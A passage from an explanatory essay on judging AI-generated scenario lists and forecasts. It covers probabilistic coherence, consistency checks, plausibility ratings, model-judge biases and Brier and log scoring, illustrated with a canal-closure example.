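Probabilities can add up to 100% and still contradict one another. Suppose the model attaches these probabilities to its original five scenarios: RK 35%, RK reworded 20%, PK 20%, CW 20% and RW 5%. They add up to 100%, but the first two scenarios are the same outcome with different probabilities. If tickets are priced at these probabilities, a trader can buy half a ticket at 0.20 and sell half a ticket at 0.35. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps 0.075. RW can't happen, so its probability should also be zero.

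Three different scenarios with a total of 85% can also be coherent, because the other 15% can go to a catch-all.

### How large is the contradiction?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee with total stakes of at most one unit:

max over bets b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

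Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the trader buys on it, which is negative for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The formula finds the worst outcome for each set of bets, then picks the bets whose worst outcome is best. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. To make them coherent, at least one probability has to change by at least this much, and none has to change by more. In the canal case, lowering each probability by 0.05 gives 50%, 25% and 25%. Smaller changes wouldn't be enough, because the three probabilities have to fall by 0.15 in total.

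Asking about more events can reveal more incoherence. Suppose the company also asks whether insurers will keep providing cover, and the model gives this a probability of 40%. The canal can fully reopen only if they do, so continued cover should be at least as likely as a full reopening, which the model put at 55%. A trader can buy half a ticket on continued cover, sell half a ticket on the reopening and keep at least 0.075. The measure rises from 0.05 to 0.075 even though the first three answers haven't changed, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

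### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested models on stock prices, where the logical relationships between events are known in advance. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The four basic ranges were below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These combine into 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked each question in a separate session.

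In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%, and the gap is enough for a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 dates), with 365,100 answers. Average incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

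Part of that correlation follows from how forecasts are scored. A theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent one scores better whatever happens. In the canal case, the total squared error of 55%, 30% and 30% is 0.3825 if the canal fully reopens and 0.8825 if it doesn't. The adjusted figures of 50%, 25% and 25% reduce these errors to 0.375 and 0.875. Dividing each original figure by 1.15 also makes the total 100%, but it doesn't guarantee a better score, and it raises the error to 0.408 if the canal fully reopens.

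A model with an incoherence of 0.2 across the 14 stock events has a built-in penalty of at least 0.2² ÷ 14 ≈ 0.003. The range of Brier scores was only 0.019, so this penalty could account for a noticeable part of the difference between models.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B:

- **Joint events.** They showed the model two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, such as whether both returns would be below −1. This raised incoherence by 0.0024, which is more than the model's original average. Adding questions can raise the measure by itself, so they also compared sets of equal size. Sets with closer logical links still produced more incoherence.
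- **Relevant information.** Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Counts of how often past returns fell in each range lowered it, but instructions to start from those counts raised it.
- **Irrelevant details.** Even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning raised incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note that the person felt optimistic and from one that guessed "around 70%" while admitting to know little about forecasting. A pull towards 70% on every question would have this effect, because an event and its opposite can't both be 70% likely.

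They also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead. Incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. It can be measured even though nobody knows those returns yet.

### Ten checks on world events

Two years earlier, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to politics, technology and other news. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, then used models to generate logically related questions. They put each question separately to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

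A trader who could keep betting at fixed prices would make an unlimited profit. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by capping the stakes, whereas Paleka and colleagues let the prices move as the trader bets. For an event with probability p whose opposite has probability q, their arbitrage metric is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If the probability of an event (p) is 50% and that of its opposite (q) is 60%, the score is 0.010. If p is 89% and q is 1%, it is 0.057. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, but the second score is more than five times worse because 89% for the event implies 11% for its opposite, eleven times the 1% given. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the pairs they made from the website questions.

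The table shows five of the ten checks they used, with the canal as the example, each with the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A high positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(insurers stay) × P(partly open if they stay) = P(both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
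| And | P(closed and insurers leave) is no higher than either alone, and not too low | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(closed) + P(not closed) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(closed) = the weighted average of its values if insurers stay and if they leave | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(closed or insurers leave) is at least as high as either alone, and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
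| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks are therefore a good guide to accuracy, while others are almost useless. Even the good ones may mostly reflect the models' general capability. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures for the ten checks. A second metric, which expresses each violation in standard deviations, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

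### Does removing contradictions improve accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. For each question, their program also asked a related one, such as its opposite, and replaced the two answers with the consistent pair that would earn a trader the most. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster can pass the check on opposites without being accurate, by answering 50% to every question.

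The 2007 theorem concerns the total error over all the related events, so a repair can still increase the error on the one question the user asked. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example in which a model puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%, and the smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the 40% was right, the repair has made that estimate less accurate, and the numbers alone don't show which one to change.

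Yuan and colleagues therefore used the reasoning behind each forecast. They collected forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on 1,587 questions and on related questions that another model had written. They compared several ways of reconciling them:

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Make the smallest adjustment that removes the contradictions | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its numbers consistent | +4.0% |
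| Train a small model to reconcile the forecasts without their reasoning | −2.7% |
| Train a small model to reconcile the forecasts with their reasoning | −9.3% |

The last method also removed 82–90% of the incoherence, but this doesn't seem to be why the forecasts became more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues trained the small model without a penalty for contradictions, the Brier score fell by about as much (9.7%), even though much more incoherence remained. The small model probably became more accurate by learning from past outcomes how to weigh the reasoning.

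Training for accuracy has a mixed effect on consistency too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news, and it became more accurate on later events. They then tested its consistency on questions about events up to 2028, which Paleka and colleagues had published for long-term testing. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%. The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, which doesn't match its detailed results. It is too early to know whether the trained model's forecasts for 2028 are more accurate.

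### Coherent but wrong

Suppose the model tells the freight company that there is a 100% chance the canal will be fully open and a 0% chance of each of the other two possibilities. These probabilities are coherent, so no trader can guarantee a profit against them, but if the canal stays closed, they are as wrong as a forecast can be. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

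Overconfidence can make a model look more coherent. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models against an opponent that searched for Dutch books. Incoherence fell almost to zero in one seven-billion-parameter model, but the model had become nearly certain about most test items.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a related problem when they asked a model two-step questions. A model should be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when it is given the answer to the first. When the model stated its confidence, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, largely because it nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%. Matta and colleagues also estimated confidence from how often 16 replies to the same question agreed. These estimates broke the rule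 31% of the time but were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A low rate of rule-breaking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%.

Coherence also doesn't show whether a list is complete. Probabilities of 60% for RK, 25% for PK and 15% for CW are coherent, but they leave 0% for PW and CK.

### One list or separate questions

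A model that gives all its probabilities in one list can use the earlier numbers to set the last one so that the total is 100%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, its incoherence fell to roughly what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with weaker logical links increased it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting, likewise found that most models did very well on consistency checks among the possible outcomes of a single event.

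Asking about each possibility separately is a harder test of whether the probabilities agree. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has little information about an actor. It might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to the incompatible claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that mentioning a claim makes the model more likely to accept it, especially when it has little information about the subject.

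Their results on trivia questions fit this explanation. They had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each question separately, and its total confidence across the ten was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly. A total well above 100% may therefore be a sign that the model's answer is wrong. If so, forcing the probabilities in a single list to add up to 100% would hide a useful warning.

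The freight company could ask for the probabilities both as a list and in separate questions. Suppose the list gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and the separate questions give 55%, 30% and 30%. The list is easier to plan with, but its total of 100% is only weak evidence that the model's estimates are stable. The gap between the two sets shows how much the answers depend on the format. Both sets may also differ from how often the model would give each outcome if asked for just one.

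### Asking for the same list again

A model might also give a different list each time it answers the same request. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* by asking models which of 300 American airports a traveller would fly to. Each reply had to give a probability for every airport, and the researchers repeated the same request up to 20 times at a low temperature.

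The replies agreed more on the most likely destinations than on the unlikely ones. In 36 of 74 pairs of replies from the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, the top five airports were identical. But for a traveller from Indianapolis, one reply gave 19 airports a probability above zero, while 20 replies together included 32. For a smaller Llama model, the number rose from 29 in one reply to 100 across 20.

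If scenarios behave like airports, repeated lists for the canal would consistently show RK as the most likely outcome but differ on PW. That would be a problem for a company whose worst losses would come from an unlikely scenario.

Changing the model altered the answers more than repeating the request did. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the 20 traveller profiles. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with real travel data, so the study doesn't show which model was more accurate.

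Averaging several lists makes the result steadier, and the average of coherent lists is always coherent. But averaging can hide disagreement. If one reply gives the canal outcomes 90%, 5% and 5% and another gives 10%, 45% and 45%, the average is 50%, 25% and 25%, which looks like a moderate judgement that neither reply made. An evaluator who averages lists should report how much the lists varied.

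When a model is asked about each possibility separately, averaging its repeated answers removes random errors but not consistent ones. If it answers 55%, 30% and 30% every time, the averages still add up to 115%. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts per question, the error between events and their opposites fell by 76%, but the error across sets of three or more outcomes fell by only 21%. Andrews and Sarkar gained little from averaging because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

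## What do plausibility and quality ratings measure?

Evaluators often ask people or a model judge to rate each scenario, for example from 1 to 5 for plausibility. A plausible scenario could happen but doesn't have to be probable. All five admissible canal scenarios could deserve a 5 for plausibility, although at most one can be more likely than not.

A high plausibility rating is therefore a reason to keep a scenario on the list, but not a reason to expect it. The rating also depends on what the rater knows, so someone who hasn't heard of the canal authority's rule might rate RW highly.

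### Why detailed stories seem likelier

The "and" check on stated probabilities is based on the conjunction rule, under which two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Suppose the canal is partly open in one scenario, and in another it is partly open because salvage crews have dragged a wreck aside. The second scenario is a better story, but it can't be more probable, because whenever it comes true, the first does too.

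In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second.

Some students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the combination as likelier. When people rated the original two statements on a nine-point scale, 82% of students with no training in statistics made the mistake, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

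Knowing the subject did not help much. When doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

In the experiments closest to scenario planning, one group estimated the probability that an outcome would occur in 1983, and another group estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Students answered the question about the flood, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered the others.

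| Outcome | Cause added | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who rated the invasion and the suspension together gave a probability more than three times as high as those who rated the suspension alone. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But the rating depended on whether the writer mentioned a cause, which is a problem for anyone comparing scenarios by their ratings. This is true even if the higher estimate was reasonable. Perhaps the invasion hadn't occurred to the group that rated the suspension alone, and thinking of it would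 reasonably have raised their figure. That explanation doesn't cover the doctors or the people who answered the Linda problem, because they saw both options together.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite likely, and that high probability raises people's estimate that both events would happen.

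The error can grow with the number of steps. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the whole scenario has a probability of only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. The other 67% is split among five points where the sequence could break, each with at most a 20% chance. Tversky and Kahneman argue that judging by scenarios makes people favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways.

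Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which is what a plausibility rating is for. Anyone who wants probabilities could ask about the bare outcomes before reading the stories. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people are much less likely to make the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than its bare outcome when the question is about numbers of cases. The freight company could ask how many of 100 similar closures would end with the canal partly open.

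### The same scenarios, different raters

Ratings can differ widely between people and models. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write 8,356 scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents assist with or take over particular tasks at work. 45 workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356. The average scores out of 5 included:

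| Quality | Workers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The model rated the scenarios as more plausible than the workers did, but much less original. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns from the large amount of text it was trained on, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. The samples may also explain part of the gap. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so their 450 sets of ratings seem to cover only about 100 different scenarios.

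If the guess is right, an originality score measures how familiar a scenario is to the rater. A model judge might call PW, in which ships use a partly open canal without cover, routine, but the scenario would still be valuable to a freight company whose staff had never considered it.

La Malfa and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score out of 5, but when the researchers grouped the scores as positive, neutral or negative, the models agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time. Nearly every scenario got a high score, so the models could agree this often largely by chance. Two judges that each approved a random 99% of the scenarios would agree about 98% of the time.

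People also disagree with one another about which scenarios are plausible. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) collected 2,925 scenarios for using household products, also from GPT-4o mini. Fifteen people marked the implausible ones, with three checking each scenario. All three accepted 82.9% of the scenarios, and at least two rejected 3.0%.

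The strictest rater rejected 21.5% of the scenarios they saw, and the most lenient rejected 2.4%. The two may have seen different products, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. The strictest rater made roughly a fifth of all rejections, so an evaluator who relied on one rater could get a very different result with a different one.

Hagiri and colleagues then sorted the 89 scenarios that at least two people had rejected. Only eight were rejected because the situation was improbable, such as hosting a hair-removal event at home. In 35, someone used the product inappropriately, and 21 described choosing, buying or looking after a product instead of using it. Many scenarios for a kitchen paper holder were about the paper rather than the holder. Annotators were instructed to judge both whether a scenario was realistic and whether it used the product properly, so the "plausibility"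 score mostly identified answers that didn't fit the request.

Rejected scenarios also tended to come late in the model's lists. Keeping only the first five scenarios for each product reduced the number rejected from 89 to 28. Since the lists averaged about ten items, this lowered the rejection rate from 3.0% to about 1.9%. But it also discarded about half of the scenarios, nearly all of them acceptable, including any unusual possibilities.

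### Comparing whole sets

HypoArena, the benchmark in *Before the Action*, rates whole sets of hypotheses as well as single ones. It has 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations. In each case, the model receives the facts as they might have looked before anyone reached a conclusion, then proposes hypotheses with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

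Each case began as a finished paper or report. One AI agent rewrote it, keeping facts such as times and measurements but removing conclusions and statements about causes. A second agent checked that the answer hadn't leaked into the text and that the evidence supported the reference hypotheses. Human experts examined 60 cases, and 92% passed every check.

Hindsight may still affect the cases, because the agent that selected the facts had read the answer. If a strike had turned out to be the cause in the canal case, the text would probably mention wage talks.

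HypoArena has six criteria, three for each hypothesis and three for the set:

- Grounding: the hypothesis follows from specific facts in the case.
- Insight: it combines those facts into something that isn't obvious.
- Justification: the evidence supports the claim without overstating it.
- Breadth: the set covers several directions that the facts support.
- Distinctness: its members don't repeat one another.
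- Usefulness: the set helps someone decide what to investigate or test next.

However, most of the benchmark doesn't test sets of hypotheses. The 625 scientific cases ask for one each, and only the other 363 ask for several.

The researchers first had a model judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, score the answers from 1 to 5. It gave almost everything a high score, and in the scientific fields 95–98% of its scores were 4 or above. The researchers tested 15 models with and without a set of analytic techniques, and ranked these 30 entries together with the reference hypotheses, which counted as one more entry. The average scores of all 31 entries fell between 4.00 and 4.85.

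The main ranking therefore uses pairwise comparison. The judge reads the case and two sets of hypotheses, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". These give A a score of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The judge then compares the same sets with their positions swapped, and A's final score is the average of the two. If the judge slightly prefers whichever set comes first, A gets 0.75 in one position and 0.25 in the other, which averages to 0.5, a tie.

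The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model turns the results into a ranking. It gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and uses a number θ to control how common ties are:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ + θ√(sᵢsⱼ))

P(tie) = θ√(sᵢsⱼ) ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ + θ√(sᵢsⱼ))

For example, if two models have strengths of 2 and 1 and θ is 0.5, the stronger one wins 54% of comparisons, the weaker one wins 27%, and 19% are ties. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons and converts them to ratings around 1,500.

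Without the analytic techniques, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 came first and second with ratings of 1,654 and 1,653, followed by GPT-5.4 with 1,631. The reference hypotheses came fourth with 1,591, and Kimi K2.5 came last with 1,290. Newer models have since replaced the top three models.

*Before the Action* presents the wide spread of these ratings, up to 725 times that of the 1–5 scores, as an advantage. That ratio means little because the two scales use different units. Multiplying every rating by ten would make the ratio ten times larger without adding any information. It matters more whether the entries are ranked correctly, and the two methods rank them differently. Among the 31 entries, the reference hypotheses came eighth in the comparisons but first in the scores, although the same model judged both.

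### Do experts agree with the judge?

Experts in biomedicine, finance and social science made 1,500 comparisons of their own. The researchers compared the experts' ranking of the models with the judge's using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Overall, τ was 0.90, which means that the experts and the judge put 95% of the pairs of models in the same order, assuming no ties. In finance τ was 0.97, in social science 0.85, and in biomedicine only 0.53, which corresponds to agreement on about 77% of pairs. Experts in biomedicine ranked Qwen 3.6 Plus sixth out of 16 models, while the judge ranked it fifteenth.

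The main text attributes the low figure to "interdisciplinary noise", but according to an appendix, the analysis doesn't identify the cause. A small sample may have contributed. The experts' published win rates in biomedicine are all consistent with fewer than 20 comparisons per model, so a few different verdicts could have moved a model several places in the ranking.

The experts chose between two sets at a time and did not give scores out of 5. Their agreement with the judge therefore supports its comparisons but doesn't directly show that the comparisons are better than the scores.

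Rankings are also much more reliable than single verdicts, because errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of cases. When a second judge, MiMo-V2-Pro, repeated the comparisons, its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's, but the two judges gave the same result (a win for either side or a tie) in only 66% of individual comparisons. The freight company is comparing just two lists for one canal, so it would get a single, less reliable verdict.

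### When more analysis loses ideas

Analysts have developed techniques to stop themselves settling on one explanation too early. In one version of the HypoArena test, models could choose from 12 of these techniques. One is to compare every hypothesis with every piece of evidence and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Another is to assume the leading hypothesis is wrong and work out how the reasoning could have failed.

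The effect varied by model. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60. A model's performance without the techniques barely predicted whether it would benefit from them (rank correlation −0.10).

In several logs, a model came up with a range of plausible explanations while working through the techniques, then left many of them out of its final answer, which may explain some of the losses. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it may account for only a small part of the decline. A user can guard against such omissions by asking for the working notes or a list of rejected possibilities with the reason for each rejection.

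If developers tune their models to do well in such comparisons, the judge's instructions may lead the models to leave ideas out. Breadth is one of the six criteria, but the judge is also supposed to prefer a few well-supported hypotheses to many loosely supported ones, and to look for the weakest hypothesis in each set. Suppose one canal list contains RK, PK and CW, and another adds PW with a thin explanation. The judge could prefer the shorter list, even though the longer one covers more of the admissible set.

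### What if both sets omit the same thing?

The HypoArena judge is given the case and the two sets, but no list of what they should contain. If one canal set includes CK and the other doesn't, the judge can notice the difference. If neither includes PW, the omission hurts both equally and doesn't affect which one wins.

Adding more models to the comparison doesn't help unless one of their sets includes the missing possibility. If ten models all omit PW, their ranking would be the same whether PW was trivial or disastrous. The reference hypotheses partly solve this because the judge compares them like any other set, so it sees any missing possibility they include. But they come from the report's conclusions, so they can also omit explanations that the original investigators never considered.

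A score for breadth could penalize outputs for all omitting the same possibility, but only if the judge thought of that possibility on its own. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people are bad at this, and a model judge may overlook the same possibilities as the models it is judging. Having the judge write its own list before it sees the others would catch some of these gaps.

### When people disagree

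Averaging can hide disagreement between raters, as it can between a model's replies. If 12 of 25 people rate a scenario 5 out of 5, 12 rate it 1 and one rates it 3, the average is 3, although only one person gave it that score. An insurer and a shipping manager might well disagree this much about a story in which ships sail without insurance.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected enough ratings to examine disagreement between raters. It used 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons in total. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

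Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score:

- 56 language models' estimates of how predictable the text of each answer was
- scores from six reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use in post-training
- ratings from four model judges, including GPT-4o

All three kinds tracked the human ratings less closely for answers on which people disagreed, and for answers that people considered about equally good.

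Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. If the true quality varies with a standard deviation of s and the error with a standard deviation of e, the correlation between the score and the quality is

r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1, r is 0.71. If the evaluator then picks answers of more similar quality, so that s falls to 0.5, r drops to 0.45 even though the judge is just as accurate. The same can happen with answers people disagree about, since their average ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The results therefore don't prove that judges make larger errors on these answers.

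They do show that automatic scores are a poor way to choose between options that people consider about equally good. In post-training, a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher can push the language model towards that answer for no good reason. An evaluator of canal scenarios could partly avoid this problem by reporting the spread of ratings and treating small differences in the average as ties.

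### Do judges prefer long answers and their own?

Model judges' scores also depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as the order and length of the answers. Swapping the answers' positions deals with order, but length is harder to control. Ansari and colleagues report a 2026 test in which researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and the answers still received high scores. HypoArena's instructions to its judge state that length is not quality, but they may not remove the preference for longer answers.

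For scenarios, a preference for length would add to the problem that Tversky and Kahneman found. Extra detail could raise a scenario's score with people, who find the story more convincing, and with a model judge, which may give longer text higher scores. But each added event either lowers the probability of the whole scenario or leaves it unchanged.

A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. This is difficult to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, the judge's own answer may really be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The measure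 of bias is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest.

Labelling each answer with its model's name reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so judges favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. This could reflect a consistent preference, where a model that tends to write complete answers also ranks complete answers highly, including its own.

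In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about a story's events, characters, setting and style. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average, mostly because some models made better selections, which other judges also rated highly. The overall preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for these differences in quality and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

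The two studies are compatible if judges favour their own way of writing, or the content they would include in a full answer. Possibility sets are usually written as prose, so the medical result is probably more relevant to them.

Chae and colleagues also found that a label alone could change a score. Judges gave a selection about 4.9 on average when told it was "your own", and 4.5 when told it came from "another language model". The difference was the same whether or not the label was true, and it appeared in all ten judges. The medical study used model names instead, which may identify an output as the judge's own less clearly than "your own" does.

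The freight company can reduce these effects by hiding where each list came from and using a judge from a company that made neither list. It can also cut each scenario down to its outcome, such as RK or PW, before asking which list covers more. That removes most differences in style and length, but also the causes, so the company would have to compare the causes separately.

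## How is a set scored once events or experiments have tested it?

Suppose that after six months the canal is partly open, but insurers have withdrawn their cover (PW). The freight company can now compare the model's list with what happened. How it does this depends on whether the list came with probabilities.

Assume that it did, and that the model gave RK 50%, PK 25%, CW 15% and "something else" 10%. PW isn't on the list, so the entry that came true is "something else".

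### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each probability qᵢ and the result oᵢ, which is 1 for the entry that came true and 0 for the others:

Brier score = Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

For the canal this is 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + (0.10 − 1)² = 1.145, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Some studies, including *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, average the entries instead of adding them, which would give 0.286.

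The logarithmic score, or log loss, uses only the probability of the entry that came true:

log loss = −ln q

Here it is −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30. A perfect forecast scores 0, and there is no upper limit.

These numbers mean little without a comparison. A forecaster who gave 25% to each of the four entries would have scored 0.75 and 1.39, so the model did worse than someone with no information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares models with prediction markets, because an event that is very uncertain a week ahead can be almost settled a few hours before it happens. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, the market's average Brier score was 0.187 and GPT-5's was 0.184.

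Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. Many simpler penalties lack this property. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of resolving "yes", and one forecaster says 60% while another says 100%. If the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the result, the first forecaster's average penalty would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the second's only 0.40, so exaggerating would improve the score. If the gap is squared, the average penalties are 0.24 and 0.40, so the forecaster who said 60% does better. Counting correct predictions can't separate the two, because both would predict "yes" and be right 60% of the time.

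The general proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are pᵢ but states qᵢ, the expected Brier score is

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² + (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The first part is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, and the second doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. With the log loss, stating the qᵢ instead of the pᵢ adds Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the expected loss, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

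Only the Brier score depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. If the model had put 90% on RK and 10% on "something else", its log loss would still be 2.30, but its Brier score would rise to 1.62. The log loss penalizes very small probabilities much more heavily. It is 4.61 if an event with a stated probability of 1% happens, and infinite if the stated probability was zero.

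### What the catch-all changes

Suppose the model had left out "something else" and divided its 10% among RK, PK and CW in proportion to their existing probabilities. PW would then have a probability of zero. Or suppose the model had replaced "something else" with the two missing scenarios, at 5% each.

| What the model does with the last 10% | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to "something else" | 1.145 | 2.30 |
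| Shares it among RK, PK and CW | 1.414 | infinite |
| Gives CK 5% and PW 5% | 1.240 | 3.00 |

Leaving out the catch-all makes both scores worse, as it should. An evaluator who scores only the three named scenarios could miss this, because their squared gaps add up to just 0.41, which suggests a good forecast.

The last row is more troubling because its list scores worse than the list with the catch-all, even though it is the only one that would have warned the freight company about PW. The scores are proper for a fixed set of outcomes, and these two lists divide the outcomes differently. To compare them fairly, the evaluator has to use the same outcomes for both. Splitting the catch-all equally between CK and PW would produce a tie, but that split isn't in the model's answer. Fixing the outcomes before anyone answers is better, though it tells the model which possibilities to consider, which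 removes part of the test.

### One guess with a probability

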